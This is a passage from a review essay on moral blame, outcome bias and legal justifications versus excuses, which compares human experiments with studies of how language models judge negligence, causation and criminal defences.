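Chockler and Halpern deliberately left out intentions and alternatives. They note that Truman was clearly responsible in part for the deaths in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but that deciding whether he acted reprehensibly requires considering what else he could have done. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, add the alternatives. For an action $a$, an alternative $a'$ and a bad outcome $\varphi$, they first calculate how much more likely the action made the outcome, by the agent's own estimate:

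$$\delta = \max\big(0,\; P(\varphi \mid a) - P(\varphi \mid a')\big)$$

They then reduce this figure if the alternative would have cost the agent more:

$$\text{blameworthiness} = \delta \times \frac{N - \max\big(0,\; \text{cost}(a') - \text{cost}(a)\big)}{N}$$

The agent's overall blameworthiness is the highest value across the alternatives. $N$ is a number larger than the cost of any available action. The larger it is, the less the cost of doing better reduces the agent's blameworthiness.

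One of their examples shows why blameworthiness must be defined for a particular outcome. If an agent does nothing, six people will die. If the agent pulls a lever, five of them will still die, but the sixth will have only a 0.2 probability of dying. An agent who doesn't pull the lever is not blameworthy for the five deaths, because $\delta$ is 0 for them. For the sixth death, $\delta$ is $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$.

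The cost term deals with cases like Bob's. Bob could save Tom only by giving up his own life, and he lets Tom die. Here $\delta$ is 1, the maximum, but few people would blame Bob. Suppose dying has a cost of 100 and doing nothing has a cost of 0. If $N$ is 110, Bob's blameworthiness is 10/110, or about 0.09. If $N$ is 1,000, it is 0.9. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that the choice of $N$ is somewhat subjective, so two people who agree on every fact about Bob can still differ by a factor of ten on how blameworthy he is, though the formula shows that the difference comes from $N$.

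For the original firing squad, both definitions give the same answer. If one marksman holds his fire, the prisoner still dies with a probability of 9/10, so $\delta$ is 1/10. But suppose all ten have live bullets and know it. Chockler and Halpern's definition gives each a blame of 1/10, because the death would depend on any one of them only if the other nine held their fire. The 2018 definition gives a $\delta$ of 0, because the prisoner dies whatever any one marksman does, so none of the ten is blameworthy. That is a bad result, since all ten knowingly shot a man. It also matches the familiar excuse "it would have happened anyway", which anyone risks accepting if they assess members of a group one at a time, by comparing what each did with what each could have done.

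### Frank, Su and the flood

Outcomes can't affect blame under either definition, so neither explains why they affect how much people blame someone. *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* (Kneer and Skoczeń, 2023) begins with a milder version of the drunk-driver example. Frank and Su both drive to work, well rested and within the speed limit. A child jumps in front of Frank's car and dies, while Su arrives without incident. People who read only about Frank tend to judge their driver more harshly than people who read only about Su. This conflicts with the widely held principle that people are morally responsible only for what they can control.

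Kneer and Machery found in 2019 that when people see cases like the two drivers side by side, the vast majority judge both agents identically. Philosophers had assumed that the difference in judgment would remain in a direct comparison, which would make it a real clash between moral intuitions. The philosophical problem may therefore be smaller than it looked, but the practical problem remains because people judging a real case see only one outcome.

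Kneer and Skoczeń ran ten experiments with 2,043 participants to find out what goes wrong. In the first, 169 Americans read about Ms. Russel, a strawberry farmer who houses her fruit pickers near a river that flooded two years ago. In previous years she paid for flood protection. This year she believes there will be no flood and spends the money on the workers' kitchens. In one version, the river stays low. In the other, an unexpected downpour floods the houses and kills a worker and his two children.

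Participants who read about the flood blamed Ms. Russel more and wanted more punishment for her. They also thought that a flood had been more likely, that she had weaker reasons to expect a dry year, and that she had been more negligent. Once the researchers controlled for these other ratings, the ending no longer had a significant effect of its own on blame ($p = .160$). In the same kind of analysis for punishment, the ratings accounted for only about a third of the effect.

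Kneer and Skoczeń conclude that blame rises after a bad outcome mostly because of hindsight bias. After a flood, people exaggerate how foreseeable it was, so Ms. Russel seems to them to have ignored a serious risk. If that is right, people are applying a sensible rule about negligence to a distorted estimate of the risk. But people also seem to punish for the result itself, and Kneer and Skoczeń do not consider that part a bias.

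They also tried three ways to reduce the distortion. Asking people to estimate the probability before they learned the ending helped somewhat, but the ending still changed their ratings of probability, negligence, blame and punishment by at least 0.46 standard deviations. Asking them to imagine other endings also helped somewhat. Having an expert state the actual probability worked best.

The fixed order of the questions weakens the statistical analysis. Participants always rated probability first, then negligence, then blame and punishment, so someone who had just called Ms. Russel negligent may have blamed her more to be consistent. The correlations also fit Alicke's theory that people want to blame her as soon as they read about the deaths and then adjust their view of the risk to match. The expert's statement is better evidence because it changes what people believe about the risk without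 changing how terrible the flood was.

### Whether the inference is a mistake

In *Moral luck and the roles of outcome and negligence in moral judgments*, Nobes, Panagiotaki and Martin (2023) also think that outcomes affect blame mainly through negligence, but they offer a more charitable explanation. They point out that most stories in this field omit whether the agent was careful. Readers of Cushman's accident story don't learn whether Jenny asked the teacher about the heat or told her partner to wear gloves. If the partner gets burned, readers can reasonably suppose that Jenny did neither. In an earlier study, Nobes and Martin found that people who were told nothing about an agent's carefulness rated her as negligent as did people who read that she had been careless.

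The same argument applies to some of the evidence that people in different cultures give different weight to intentions. In a story from the cross-cultural research, a man at a crowded party trips and hits a seated stranger in the face. Yasawan people in Fiji judged such accidents more severely than failed attempts to do harm, and the researchers inferred that Yasawans judge by outcomes. Nobes and colleagues reply that Yasawans may care a great deal about state of mind and judge these accidents harshly because they disapprove of carelessness.

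Nobes and colleagues' own experiments use the case of Peter Garmess, who kills a supposed burglar in his house. When Alicke and Davis first tested it in 1989, people gave Garmess an average of 3.61 out of 10 for blame if the victim really was a burglar and 5.78 if he was a family friend. Nobes and colleagues repeated the experiment with 300 people and also varied whether Garmess used a gun or a baseball bat, since people consider using a gun more negligent. The victim's identity and the weapon had only slight effects. But participants who considered Garmess more negligent gave him substantially higher ratings for wrongness, blame and punishment.

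A second experiment with 241 people used bigger contrasts. Garmess was either armed or unarmed, and the supposed intruder was either harmed or unharmed. Perceived negligence again had a large effect on all three judgments. The outcome now also had a strong direct effect, but only on punishment. People gave high punishment ratings only if Garmess had been negligent and someone had been hurt. So both research groups found that punishment depends directly on the outcome, while blame depends on it mostly through perceived negligence.

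This evidence is weaker than it looks, because varying the weapon in the first experiment made little difference. The large effect is a correlation between how negligent people thought Garmess was and how much they blamed him, and someone who already blames him may call him negligent for that reason. In an older experiment by Mazzocco, Alicke and Davis, Garmess carried no weapon and only called out, so he could not have foreseen the death. People still blamed him slightly more if the victim was innocent, which suggests that negligence isn't the whole explanation.

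The dispute affects how we should interpret $D$, the extra effect of outcomes on blame compared with wrongness. Suppose a bad outcome raises perceived negligence by $\Delta g$. Let $w$ and $b$ be the weights that people give to negligence when they judge wrongness and blame, and let $c$ be any direct effect of the outcome on blame. Then

$$\Delta W = w\,\Delta g, \qquad \Delta B = b\,\Delta g + c, \qquad D = (b - w)\,\Delta g + c.$$

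A positive $D$ can therefore come from a direct effect of the outcome, as in Cushman's causal process, or from people weighing negligence more heavily when they assign blame. Nobes and colleagues found that negligence affects wrongness too, so $w$ is not zero, and on the negligence account a bad outcome should also make the act seem more wrong. In Cushman's data it barely did, so the account holds only if $w$ is much smaller than $b$. That is plausible if people take the wrongness question to be about the welding alone, but nobody seems to have checked it by asking one group about negligence, another about wrongness and a third about blame.

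### How far a rational observer would go

Bad outcomes can be real evidence of carelessness. Suppose half of all welders are careless, and that careless welders burn their partners 30% of the time while careful ones do so 5% of the time. After a burn, the probability that the welder was careless rises from 50% to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.30}{0.5 \times 0.30 + 0.5 \times 0.05} \approx 86\%.$$

If nobody gets burned, it falls to about 42%. That difference is large, and someone who thinks worse of Jenny after the burn is reasoning correctly in this example.

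The same reasoning supports a much smaller change in the case of the flood. Say a reader can't decide whether the river floods in 10% or 30% of years, and so puts the risk at 20%. After a flood, the higher figure becomes three times as likely as the lower one, and the best estimate of the risk rises to 25%. A reader who raises the estimate to 60% is showing hindsight bias. The lower ratings of Ms. Russel's reasons for expecting a dry year are also harder to defend, because an unforeseen downpour doesn't change what she knew when she made the decision.

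Kneer and Skoczeń's main evidence for a bias is that the effect of the outcome shrinks when people see both endings. But a rational reader would respond in the same way. Someone who sees both endings knows that the same risk could turn out either way, so neither ending is evidence of how large the risk was. Readers who are given an expert's estimate of the risk also have no need to infer it from the ending. To distinguish bias from rational inference, researchers would have to measure what people believe before they learn the ending, then check whether their ratings change by the amount those beliefs justify.

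Both explanations have similar practical implications for judging a real accident. If the facts about the risk and the precautions are available, people should rely on them instead of drawing inferences from the outcome.

### Hindsight in the models of 2023

Almeida and colleagues also gave the story of Ms. Russel to the four models they had tested with the chairman story. In one study, each model first estimated the risk, then learned one of the two endings and gave six ratings. The flood ending raised all six ratings in GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2, and, as noted earlier, these effects were far larger than in humans.

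The uniformity of the models' answers explains only some of the excess. Their ratings had an average standard deviation of 0.88, compared with 1.62 for people. If people's ratings had been as uniform as the models', the largest human effect would have been about $0.83 \times 1.62 / 0.88 \approx 1.5$. That is close to the models' smallest effect (1.43) but well below most of them. So the flood also seems to have changed the models' average ratings more than people's.

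Gemini Pro gave valid answers in only 28 of 100 runs. The flood raised its two probability ratings but had no significant effect on its ratings of recklessness, negligence, blame or punishment. So few answers make it hard to conclude anything from that. Llama 2 gave only 54 valid answers, and its risk estimates differed significantly between the two groups of runs before either ending appeared ($d = 0.60$). The flood can't have caused that difference, so some of Llama 2's later differences may not be due to the flood either.

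In the other study, the models saw both endings before they rated anything. GPT-4 put the objective risk of a flood at 50% for both endings in all 99 valid runs. Its ratings of recklessness and negligence did not differ significantly between the endings, but its ratings of blame and punishment did. So $\Delta g$ was about zero and $\Delta B$ was not, which looks like a direct effect of the outcome on blame. People showed a weaker version of the same pattern, with larger differences in blame and punishment than in the other ratings, where the differences were small.

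When Claude 2.1 saw both endings, the outcome's effect on negligence fell from 5.77 to 1.73 standard deviations, but its effect on blame rose from 4.47 to 6.37 and on punishment from 2.86 to 5.62. Llama 2 became more sensitive to the outcome on every rating except the farmer's reasons. Showing both endings therefore made two of the four models harsher about the flood, although it makes people fairer.

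A less interesting explanation for the blame results is that two endings in one prompt, like two questions in one conversation, may suggest that the answers should differ. GPT-4 gave identical risk estimates in the same prompts, so it clearly didn't change every answer for that reason. But it could have treated risk as a matter of fact and changed only its answers about blame.

### What counts as the cause

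Outcome effects depend on the agent having caused the outcome, and people's moral judgments also affect their judgments of causation. *MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses a story in which a merry-go-round horse can hold only one child. Suzy is already sitting on it when Billy, who isn't allowed to get on, climbs up too, and the horse breaks. By Chockler and Halpern's definition, each child has a responsibility of 1, because the horse would not have broken if either one had stayed off. But people asked whether Billy caused it to break tend to say yes, and they often pick whoever broke a rule as the cause. Halpern's 2014 paper refines the definition of causation to account for what is normal, partly because of findings like this.

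MoCa, a benchmark, contains 144 stories about causation and 62 about moral permissibility, taken from 24 papers in cognitive science. Experts labeled each story with the factors that the original researchers had studied. For causation, these were:

- whether the outcome needed several events together or only one of them
- whether the agent knew what was going on
- whether the norm in the story was a rule or just what usually happens
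- whether the event was normal or abnormal
- whether the agent acted or failed to act
- whether the event came early or late

Twenty-five people answered yes or no for each story. A story counted as ambiguous if 40% to 60% of them said yes, and a model matched people if its answer fell into the same category as theirs. GPT-4 did best on both tasks, matching people on 43.1% of the causal stories and 41.9% of the moral ones. However, a model that answered "ambiguous" every time would have matched people on 46.8% of the moral stories, because they were split on 29 of the 62. GPT-4 still did better than chance at telling the clear cases apart.

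The more useful part of the study estimates how much each factor affects judgments. For example, the estimate for abnormality is the average probability of a "yes" across stories with an abnormal event minus the average across stories with a normal one. Abnormality made people about 25 percentage points more likely to call something a cause. It had a stronger effect on text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, and little effect on the smallest models. People were also more inclined to pick out rule violations as causes than departures from what usually happens. Text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT showed the opposite tendency, while GPT-4 and the first Claude model resembled people.

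The table gives the results for permissibility.

| Factor | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Harm as a means or a side effect | More accepting of side effects | No model had a clear preference |
| Personal force, such as pushing someone | Less accepting of it | Only ChatGPT and GPT-4 agreed |
| Harm that would happen anyway | More accepting of it | ChatGPT, Claude and GPT-4 were much more accepting of it than other models |
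| Act also saves the agent | More accepting of it | Text-davinci-003, ChatGPT and GPT-4 preferred acts that save only others |

GPT-4's similar judgments of harm as a means and harm as a side effect conflict with the results of Fränken and colleagues, who found that it distinguished the two as people do. Their stories sometimes labeled the harm "as a means to" the good result, whereas the MoCa stories come from older dilemmas, so GPT-4 may have relied on the label to distinguish the two.

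Nie and colleagues compare different stories, not versions of one story, so an effect they attribute to one factor may come from something else that tends to accompany it. The risk is real with only 62 moral stories and five factors. Misreading is a less likely explanation for the differences. When the researchers checked GPT-4's explanations for 20 answers that didn't match people's, they found none that got the facts of the story wrong.

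All of these models are obsolete, but the results still matter for testing newer ones, because causation raises the same double-counting problem as intention. A model may call Billy the cause because he broke a rule, and then treat that judgment as a further reason to blame him.

### Negligence in newer models

If outcomes affect blame through negligence, it matters what a model considers negligent. Arbel (2025) tested this in *The Generative Reasonable Person* on seven models from 2025, including GPT-5 Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro. He repeated an experiment by Christopher Jaeger in which someone fails to take a precaution and an accident follows. The stories vary in whether 90% or 10% of people take that precaution and whether it is cheap or expensive relative to the harm it prevents. Arbel presented each story in a new session. The models played ordinary Americans with specified backgrounds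 in one set of sessions and answered as themselves in the other.

The table shows how many points each factor added to the negligence score, which has 21 points.

| Who judged | Precaution is common | Precaution is cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Jaeger's participants | 4.98 | 1.11 (not significant) |
| Seven models, playing ordinary people | 9.71 | 4.41 |
| Seven models, answering as themselves | 8.50 | 6.75 |
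| Mistral Medium, playing ordinary people | 7.42 | 1.69 |

People cared mainly about what others do, whereas American law textbooks treat custom only as evidence of what is reasonable and give more weight to the cost of the precaution. The models matched people rather than the textbooks, which suggests that they weren't just reproducing legal doctrine. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro gave cost more weight than custom when playing ordinary people.

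Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula fits these judgments badly. It includes the cost of the precaution, which Jaeger's participants almost ignored, though the formula would nearly ignore it too if $N$ were very large. It has no term for how many other people take the precaution, which mattered most to the participants. That number could still affect the result indirectly, as evidence of what the agent should have known about the risk.

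The models exaggerated both effects. The effects are compared in points here, so uniform answers can't have inflated them as they would standardized effects. But the score combines a verdict of negligent or not negligent with the judge's confidence in it. A model that is always very confident will score near one end of the scale or the other, so any change of verdict will change its score a lot. Part of the exaggeration may therefore be due to overconfidence.

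The last two comparisons in the table also show that the models' answers depend on the role they are given. The cost of the precaution had about four fifths as much effect as custom when the models answered as themselves, but less than half as much when they played ordinary people. A company that asks a model whether an employee was negligent could get a different answer depending on the role it gives the model.

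Arbel did not vary the outcome, so his results can't show whether these models consider people more negligent after a worse accident. As of December 2026, no published study appears to vary the outcome for models released in 2025 or 2026. In Yu and colleagues' benchmark, every story ends badly, and the person's causal contribution is part of the background rather than one of the five dimensions they labeled. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* asks models about patients' behaviour and about the resulting disease, a related distinction but a different experiment.

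A good first test would use four versions of Ms. Russel's story, with or without the flood and with or without an expert who states the risk, and ask about negligence, wrongness and blame in separate conversations. If the flood raises a model's blame ratings only when there is no expert, the model is inferring something about the risk from the flood, rightly or wrongly. If the flood raises them just as much when the expert has put the risk at 2%, and the negligence ratings stay the same, the model is blaming Ms. Russel for bad luck.

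## Justifications and excuses in criminal judgment

Criminal courts often have to decide whether a defence shows that an act was not wrong, or only that the person who did it is not to blame. In Germany, Japan and South Korea these are separate questions, because lawyers there analyse a crime in three stages. Dubber (2005), in *The Promise of German Criminal Law*, explains the stages, which date from the early twentieth century:

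1. Offence: does the act fit the legal definition of a crime?
2. Unlawfulness: was the act against the law as a whole, or did something justify it?
3. Culpability: can the court hold this person responsible for it?

Suppose a woman kills a man who is attacking her with a knife, and another man kills a stranger during a psychotic episode.

| Stage | Killing in self-defence | Killing during psychosis |
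|---|---|---|
| Offence | Yes, she intentionally killed someone | Yes, he intentionally killed someone |
| Unlawfulness | No, she had to stop an unlawful attack | Yes, nobody was attacking him |
| Culpability | Not considered | No, he could not understand that the act was wrong |

The court finds neither killer guilty, but for different reasons: her act was lawful, while his was unlawful but he was not culpable. The law thus distinguishes wrong acts from blameworthy agents by treating unlawfulness and culpability as separate questions.

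The difference has practical consequences in German law, which allows self-defence only against an unlawful attack. A bystander may fight off the psychotic man, but the man with the knife may not fight back when the woman defends herself. Someone who knowingly helps the psychotic man kill can also be guilty of a crime, whereas someone who helps the woman is helping her do something lawful.

The legal stages don't fully match ordinary judgments. The *Übersicht*, a teaching outline from Freiburg's Institut für Kriminologie und Wirtschaftsstrafrecht, places both the agent's intention and the harmful result in the offence stage. Cushman's participants, however, considered the result mainly when they assigned blame or punishment.

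The same defence can be a justification in one case and an excuse in another. Under German law, necessity justifies an act if the interest it protects substantially outweighs the one it harms, as when a lost hiker breaks into a hut to survive a storm. Killing an innocent person to save your own life fails this test, because one life does not outweigh another. Necessity may still excuse the killing if there was no other way to avert the danger.

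Dubber describes how a German textbook applies this to Dudley and Stephens, an 1884 English case about shipwrecked sailors who killed and ate a companion. The judges sentenced them to death, and a royal pardon reduced the sentence to six months in prison. According to the textbook, the judges should have acquitted the men, but didn't because they assumed necessity could only be a justification, not an excuse. Dubber adds that the idea of a single correct solution to a case is foreign to English and American lawyers.

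Duress, or committing a crime because of a threat, raises the same problem. South Korea's *Criminal Act* exempts people from punishment if irresistible force, or a threat to their own or a relative's life or body, compels them to act. But a bank clerk who opens a safe to save her child from a gunman may seem to have done the right thing, so the threat would morally justify her act. A driver who runs over a stranger under the same threat has at best an excuse.

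### Rewriting convictions as acquittals

Public collections of Chinese criminal cases consist of convictions, so a model trained on them never sees a successful defence. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Guilt*, tried to correct this with a dataset called LJPIV. They took cases from three collections and had a language model rewrite half of them so that the defendant was innocent for one of these reasons:

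- **Lack of an offence.** The new version contradicts part of the legal definition. In an illegal logging case, where the crime requires 10 cubic metres of timber, the defendant now fells only 3.
- **Justification.** The new version adds self-defence or necessity.
- **Excuse.** The new version changes the description of the defendant, who is now too young for criminal responsibility, or mentally ill and unable to understand or control the act, or deaf, mute or blind.

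Three fifths of the innocent defendants committed no offence, a fifth have a justification, and a fifth have an excuse. Five annotators checked samples against the law and corrected mistakes over five rounds. Deafness is a questionable excuse, though, since it doesn't stop people from knowing what they are doing. South Korea's *Criminal Act*, for instance, only reduces the punishment of deaf-mute defendants.

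The models had to name the correct charge or declare the defendant innocent. DISC-LawLLM, the best of three specialised legal models, gave the correct answer for 61.07% of the guilty defendants and none of the innocent ones. It was trained on convictions and apparently named a charge in every case.

Qwen2-7B, a small general-purpose model, scored 29.82% when Zhang and colleagues asked only for a verdict and 50.71% when they asked a separate question for each of the three stages. Acquitting everyone would have scored 50%. After training on 1,120 cases, the model scored 82.68% with a single question and 86.96% with three.

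The trained model seems to have needed the separate questions to recognise defences. When the researchers dropped the question about age and mental capacity, its accuracy fell by 9.1 points. When they also dropped the question about self-defence and necessity, it fell by another 8.6. Excuses and justifications each account for only 10% of the test cases, so the model must have missed most of these defences unless it was asked about them directly.

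Those results come from the collection that also supplied the training cases. On the other two collections, the trained model's accuracy was 68.00% and 56.25%, although the lower figure is based on only 80 cases.

### A defence lawyer at each stage

A rewritten case can make the defence too conspicuous. In an example from *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Jeong and Lee, 2026), a man chokes his wife to stop her from jumping off a building, continues until she stops reacting, then locks the door and leaves. A model trained on such stories may learn to detect strange details instead of weighing the defence.

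In one real case that ended in acquittal, a passenger gets out of a car and punches the driver. The driver grapples with him, they fall, and the passenger dies of a head injury. The description doesn't mention self-defence, so a model has to infer it from the order of events.

Jeong and Lee collected 3,412 judgments from South Korean trial courts:

| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Guilty | 1,291 |
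| Not guilty, no offence | 1,464 |
| Not guilty, justification | 431 |
| Not guilty, no culpability | 226 |

Many of the acquittals for lack of an offence concern missing proof, or debts that did not amount to fraud. These cases don't test whether a model can distinguish a wrong act from a blameworthy agent. Excluding them leaves 657 relevant acquittals.

Jeong and Lee sorted the judgments by keyword, and a police investigator checked the results. The 226 acquittals for lack of culpability are a mixed group. Of these, 87 matched the phrase "no intent", which belongs in the offence stage under the Freiburg outline. Only 41 matched phrases about the defendant's capacity to understand or decide, and another 34 matched phrases about whether anyone could have expected the defendant to obey the law, the category closest to duress. Among the justifications, 118 matched "self-defence" and 175 matched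 a broader phrase about acts that do not violate social rules.

Their system, OBJECTION, has one language model play both judge and defence lawyer. It repeats the same steps for offence, unlawfulness and culpability:

1. The judge gives an initial answer.
2. The lawyer argues against it, using only defences that belong to that stage. While the issue is whether an offence took place, for example, the lawyer may not mention self-defence or insanity.
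3. The judge reads the lawyer's argument and answers again.
4. If the new answer clears the defendant, the process ends in an acquittal on that ground.

In one case, a 76-year-old man lost money at cards, returned with a knife and stabbed the defendant, causing minor wounds. After someone took the knife away, the defendant knelt on the man's neck for about ten minutes, calling the police twice, and the man died. The judge at first rejected self-defence because the danger had passed. The lawyer replied that the man was still struggling and threatening to kill the defendant, and that the defendant had no other safe way to hold him until the police came. The judge then accepted self-defence.

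The table shows the results for Qwen-2.5-7B on the South Korean cases.

| Method | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants acquitted |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on LJPIV | 82.93% | 50.12% |
| Three stages, no lawyer | 84.49% | 9.99% |
| Debate without a defence role | 42.95% | 5.34% |
| Three stages with lawyer | 16.69% | 31.29% |

The drop from 82.93% to 16.69% is Jeong and Lee's main result, but the trained model is a weak baseline. It convicted 83% of the innocent defendants and only 50% of the guilty ones, so its verdicts were worse than chance. The debate is a better baseline. Its two error rates average 24.1%, against 24.0% with the lawyer, so the two methods differ mainly in which mistakes they make.

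### Better reasoning or a higher bar for conviction

A lawyer could help a model understand a case, or could only make it more reluctant to convict. Suppose the model gives each case a score $s$ for how strongly the facts support guilt, and convicts if $s > t$. Raising the threshold $t$ protects innocent defendants but also frees guilty ones, and the model can do this without understanding anyone's defence better.

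Half of the defendants in the 560 test cases from LJPIV's main collection are guilty. Adding the lawyer to Qwen cut wrongful convictions from 53.21% of innocent defendants to 10.71%, a drop of 119 cases, and raised wrongful acquittals from 3.93% of guilty defendants to 33.93%, an increase of 84 cases. The total number of errors fell, but raising a conviction threshold that was too low can also have that effect.

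On another 500 cases, adding the lawyer slightly increased the total number of errors. Wrongful convictions fell from 38.80% to 23.20%, but wrongful acquittals rose from 2.00% to 21.60%, which works out at 112 errors instead of 102. Jeong and Lee conclude that the lawyer acts as a counterweight, moving the decision boundary without improving the reasoning. They defend accepting more wrongful acquittals in exchange for fewer wrongful convictions, arguing that a wrongful acquittal is easier to correct.

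The lawyer made some models more lenient, but Llama-3.1-8B became harsher on the South Korean cases. Its wrongful convictions rose from 36.73% to 46.39%, while its wrongful acquittals fell from 45.08% of guilty defendants to 19.05%. The full procedure therefore apparently did more than add doubt.

An appendix breaks down Qwen's wrongful convictions by the ground on which the court acquitted.

| Court's ground for acquittal | Convicted without lawyer | Convicted with lawyer |
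|---|---|---|
| No offence | 85.79% | 17.08% |
| Justification | 86.31% | 17.40% |
| No culpability | 72.57% | 12.83% |

The lawyer seems to help with justifications and excuses about as much as with missing offences. But these figures count any acquittal as correct, even one on the wrong ground. When Qwen acquitted guilty defendants, it did so at the offence stage 92% of the time. In about 68% of those offence-stage acquittals, it had found every element of the offence in its reasoning but still answered that there was no offence.

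Qwen therefore wrongly cleared about 29% of all guilty defendants at the offence stage. Someone who injures an attacker in self-defence has also committed the offence, so Qwen may well clear many such people at that stage too. Those acquittals would then count as recognising self-defence, even though Qwen had not assessed it.

Some evidence suggests that the models reasoned better with the lawyer. Jeong and Lee also score, from 0 to 1, how well the model decides the separate stages. On the South Korean cases, the lawyer raised this score from 0.21 to 0.47 for Qwen. For GPT-4.1-mini, it rose from 0.08 to 0.34 while wrongful convictions barely changed (59.71% to 58.46%), a pattern that a higher threshold would not explain. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the score rose from 0.03 to 0.33, and wrongful convictions fell from 76.75% to 61.95%. The scores are still low, and the study gives no wrongful acquittal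 rates for GPT-4.1-mini or Gemini.

### Changing one condition at a time

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *PROSE*, designed a test that can detect when a model has only shifted its threshold for convicting. They built 11,478 pairs of Chinese cases covering 261 charges. In each pair, one version supports the charge, and the other changes a single decisive condition so that the charge no longer holds. A good model should convict in the first version and acquit in the second, so a model can't do well just by being reluctant to convict.

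The new version removes part of the offence in about 36% of the pairs, adds self-defence or necessity in 18%, and adds an excuse in 46%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the new versions. Two criminal law students checked each pair independently, and a law professor settled their disagreements.

The excuses are mental incapacity, being too young, and an unavoidable mistake about the law. The last applies only to someone who knows all the relevant facts but has, for instance, received wrong advice from the responsible authority. A person who doesn't know that the goods they possess are stolen belongs in the offence group. "I didn't know" can therefore mean either that there was no offence or that there is an excuse.

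Wang and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B and GLM-4-9B, then edited the parameters of one layer in each. To calculate the edit, they compared hidden states within pairs that the model had judged correctly. They used the differences to push wrong convictions towards acquittal, while penalising changes to correct verdicts.

The first column of figures below is an estimate for the development set, based on the published counts and the share of each kind of pair. The other columns give the proportion of such failures in the test set that the edit fixed while keeping the correct conviction.

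| Condition changed | Unedited Qwen convicts in both versions | Fixed in Qwen | Fixed in GLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offence | about 37% | 56.91% | 42.22% |
| Justification | about 91% | 77.35% | 53.23% |
| Excuse | about 54% | 83.39% | 84.11% |

Unedited Qwen almost always missed self-defence and necessity but detected about half of the excuses, perhaps because the excuses are easier to spot. The incapacity stories state that a psychiatric evaluation took place and that the defendant could not understand or control the act, whereas self-defence depends on who attacked whom and when. The older Qwen model in Jeong and Lee's study also missed justifications more often than excuses when it had no lawyer.

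To check whether the edit only raised the threshold for conviction, Wang and colleagues compared it with subtracting a constant from every guilt score. They chose the constant so that both methods corrected the same share of wrong convictions. The edit was more selective, reversing 8.5% of Qwen's correct convictions and 7.1% of GLM's, while subtracting the constant reversed 17.5% and 24.3%.

The edit still affected both versions of a case similarly. Among the pairs that Qwen had failed, the median guilt score fell by 0.51 for the innocent version and by 0.47 for the guilty one. Most of the edit's advantage came from shifting some pairs more than others, and only a little from separating the two versions of the same case.

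Wang and colleagues also tried Jeong and Lee's lawyer on these pairs. It produced 10.09% wrongful convictions and 38.70% wrongful acquittals with Qwen, and 7.65% and 56.35% with GLM. These results support the view that the lawyer mostly makes small models reluctant to convict.

Ordinary fine-tuning fixed 96.27% of Qwen's failures, more than the edit did. But the fine-tuned model also convicted every time the text contained only an accusation. The edited model convicted on an accusation alone 10.3% of the time, and still convicted in 86.1% of cases with the full facts. The fine-tuned model had probably learned to convict unless it found signs of an added defence. LJPIV's training seems to have failed on real acquittals in a similar way.

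Another experiment provides evidence on whether models treat justifications and excuses differently. An edit based only on justifications (self-defence and necessity pairs) fixed 63.58% of Qwen's failures on excuses, while an edit based only on excuses fixed 17.13% of its failures on justifications. In GLM, there was little transfer in either direction (12.15% and 8.06%). Qwen may partly rely on a general signal that something clears the defendant, but the GLM result makes it hard to generalise.

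The pairs can't show whether a model distinguishes justifications from excuses, because the model's answer only indicates whether the facts establish the charge. The correct answer is "no" for both the woman who kills in self-defence and the man who kills during psychosis. A model could get every pair right and still classify the man's act as lawful. To find out, a researcher would have to ask the model whether each act was unlawful and, in a separate conversation, whether each person was culpable.

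### Duress, ignorance and incapacity in moral stories

As of December 2026, no published test of frontier models appears to vary duress or incapacity in otherwise identical moral stories and measure judgments of wrongness and blame separately. Ignorance has received slightly more attention, in work on health risks. The legal studies didn't test frontier models, since GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash are small models from 2025 and the others have at most 9 billion parameters.

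Yu and colleagues' benchmark comes closest to testing duress, because it labels whether each person acted voluntarily. But if a model blames a soldier less than his general, it may do so because the soldier was following an order or only because he has a lower rank.

A cleaner test could use a driver who deliberately runs over a pedestrian. The ratings below are invented examples, on a seven-point scale, of how a model would answer if it judged the wrongness of the act separately from the driver's blame.

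| Version | Wrongness | Blame | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 6.5 | 6.5 | – |
| A gunman threatens to kill the driver's child | 6.0 | 3.0 | −3.0 |
| The driver is having a psychotic episode | 6.0 | 1.5 | −4.5 |
| The pedestrian is about to shoot into a crowd | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

$D$ is negative for the two excuses and zero for the justification. But a model that ignored the justification would also have a $D$ of zero, so the ratings themselves matter as well as the difference between them.

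The ignorance case needs two versions, one with ignorance of fact and one with ignorance of law. If the driver doesn't know that anyone is on the road, people will probably rate the act itself as less wrong, since belief had the largest effect on wrongness judgments in Cushman's experiments. Ignorance of fact would then work partly like a justification, even though people usually call it an excuse. If the driver knows that someone is there but is mistaken about what the law allows, the ignorance is closer to a pure excuse.

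The effect of a defence may also depend on who mentions it. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) examined how models assign fault in stories with a first-person narrator. Verdicts shifted towards blaming the narrator when the researchers added self-critical remarks, and also when they added self-justifying ones. The study did not test duress or illness. If the pattern holds for those defences, a threat could lower a model's blame when the story presents it as a fact and raise it when the accused person brings it up.

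## What common moral benchmarks ask, and how stable the answers are

Researchers mostly measure moral judgment in language models with benchmarks, fixed sets of questions that usually come with reference answers. A high score means the model's answers mostly match the reference answers. The score shows that the model can distinguish wrong actions from blameworthy agents only if the questions require that distinction, and most don't.

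### What the questions ask

The ETHICS benchmark, from 2021, has parts on justice, well-being, duties, virtues and commonsense morality. Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, reproduce four of the justice questions, in which a speaker expects a boyfriend to take them to dinner. The expectation is reasonable if it is the couple's anniversary or the speaker's birthday, and unreasonable if the boyfriend's brother has died or the speaker has cheated on him. Changing only the reason is good experimental practice, but the model judges whether the expectation is justified, not whether someone should be excused for a wrong act.

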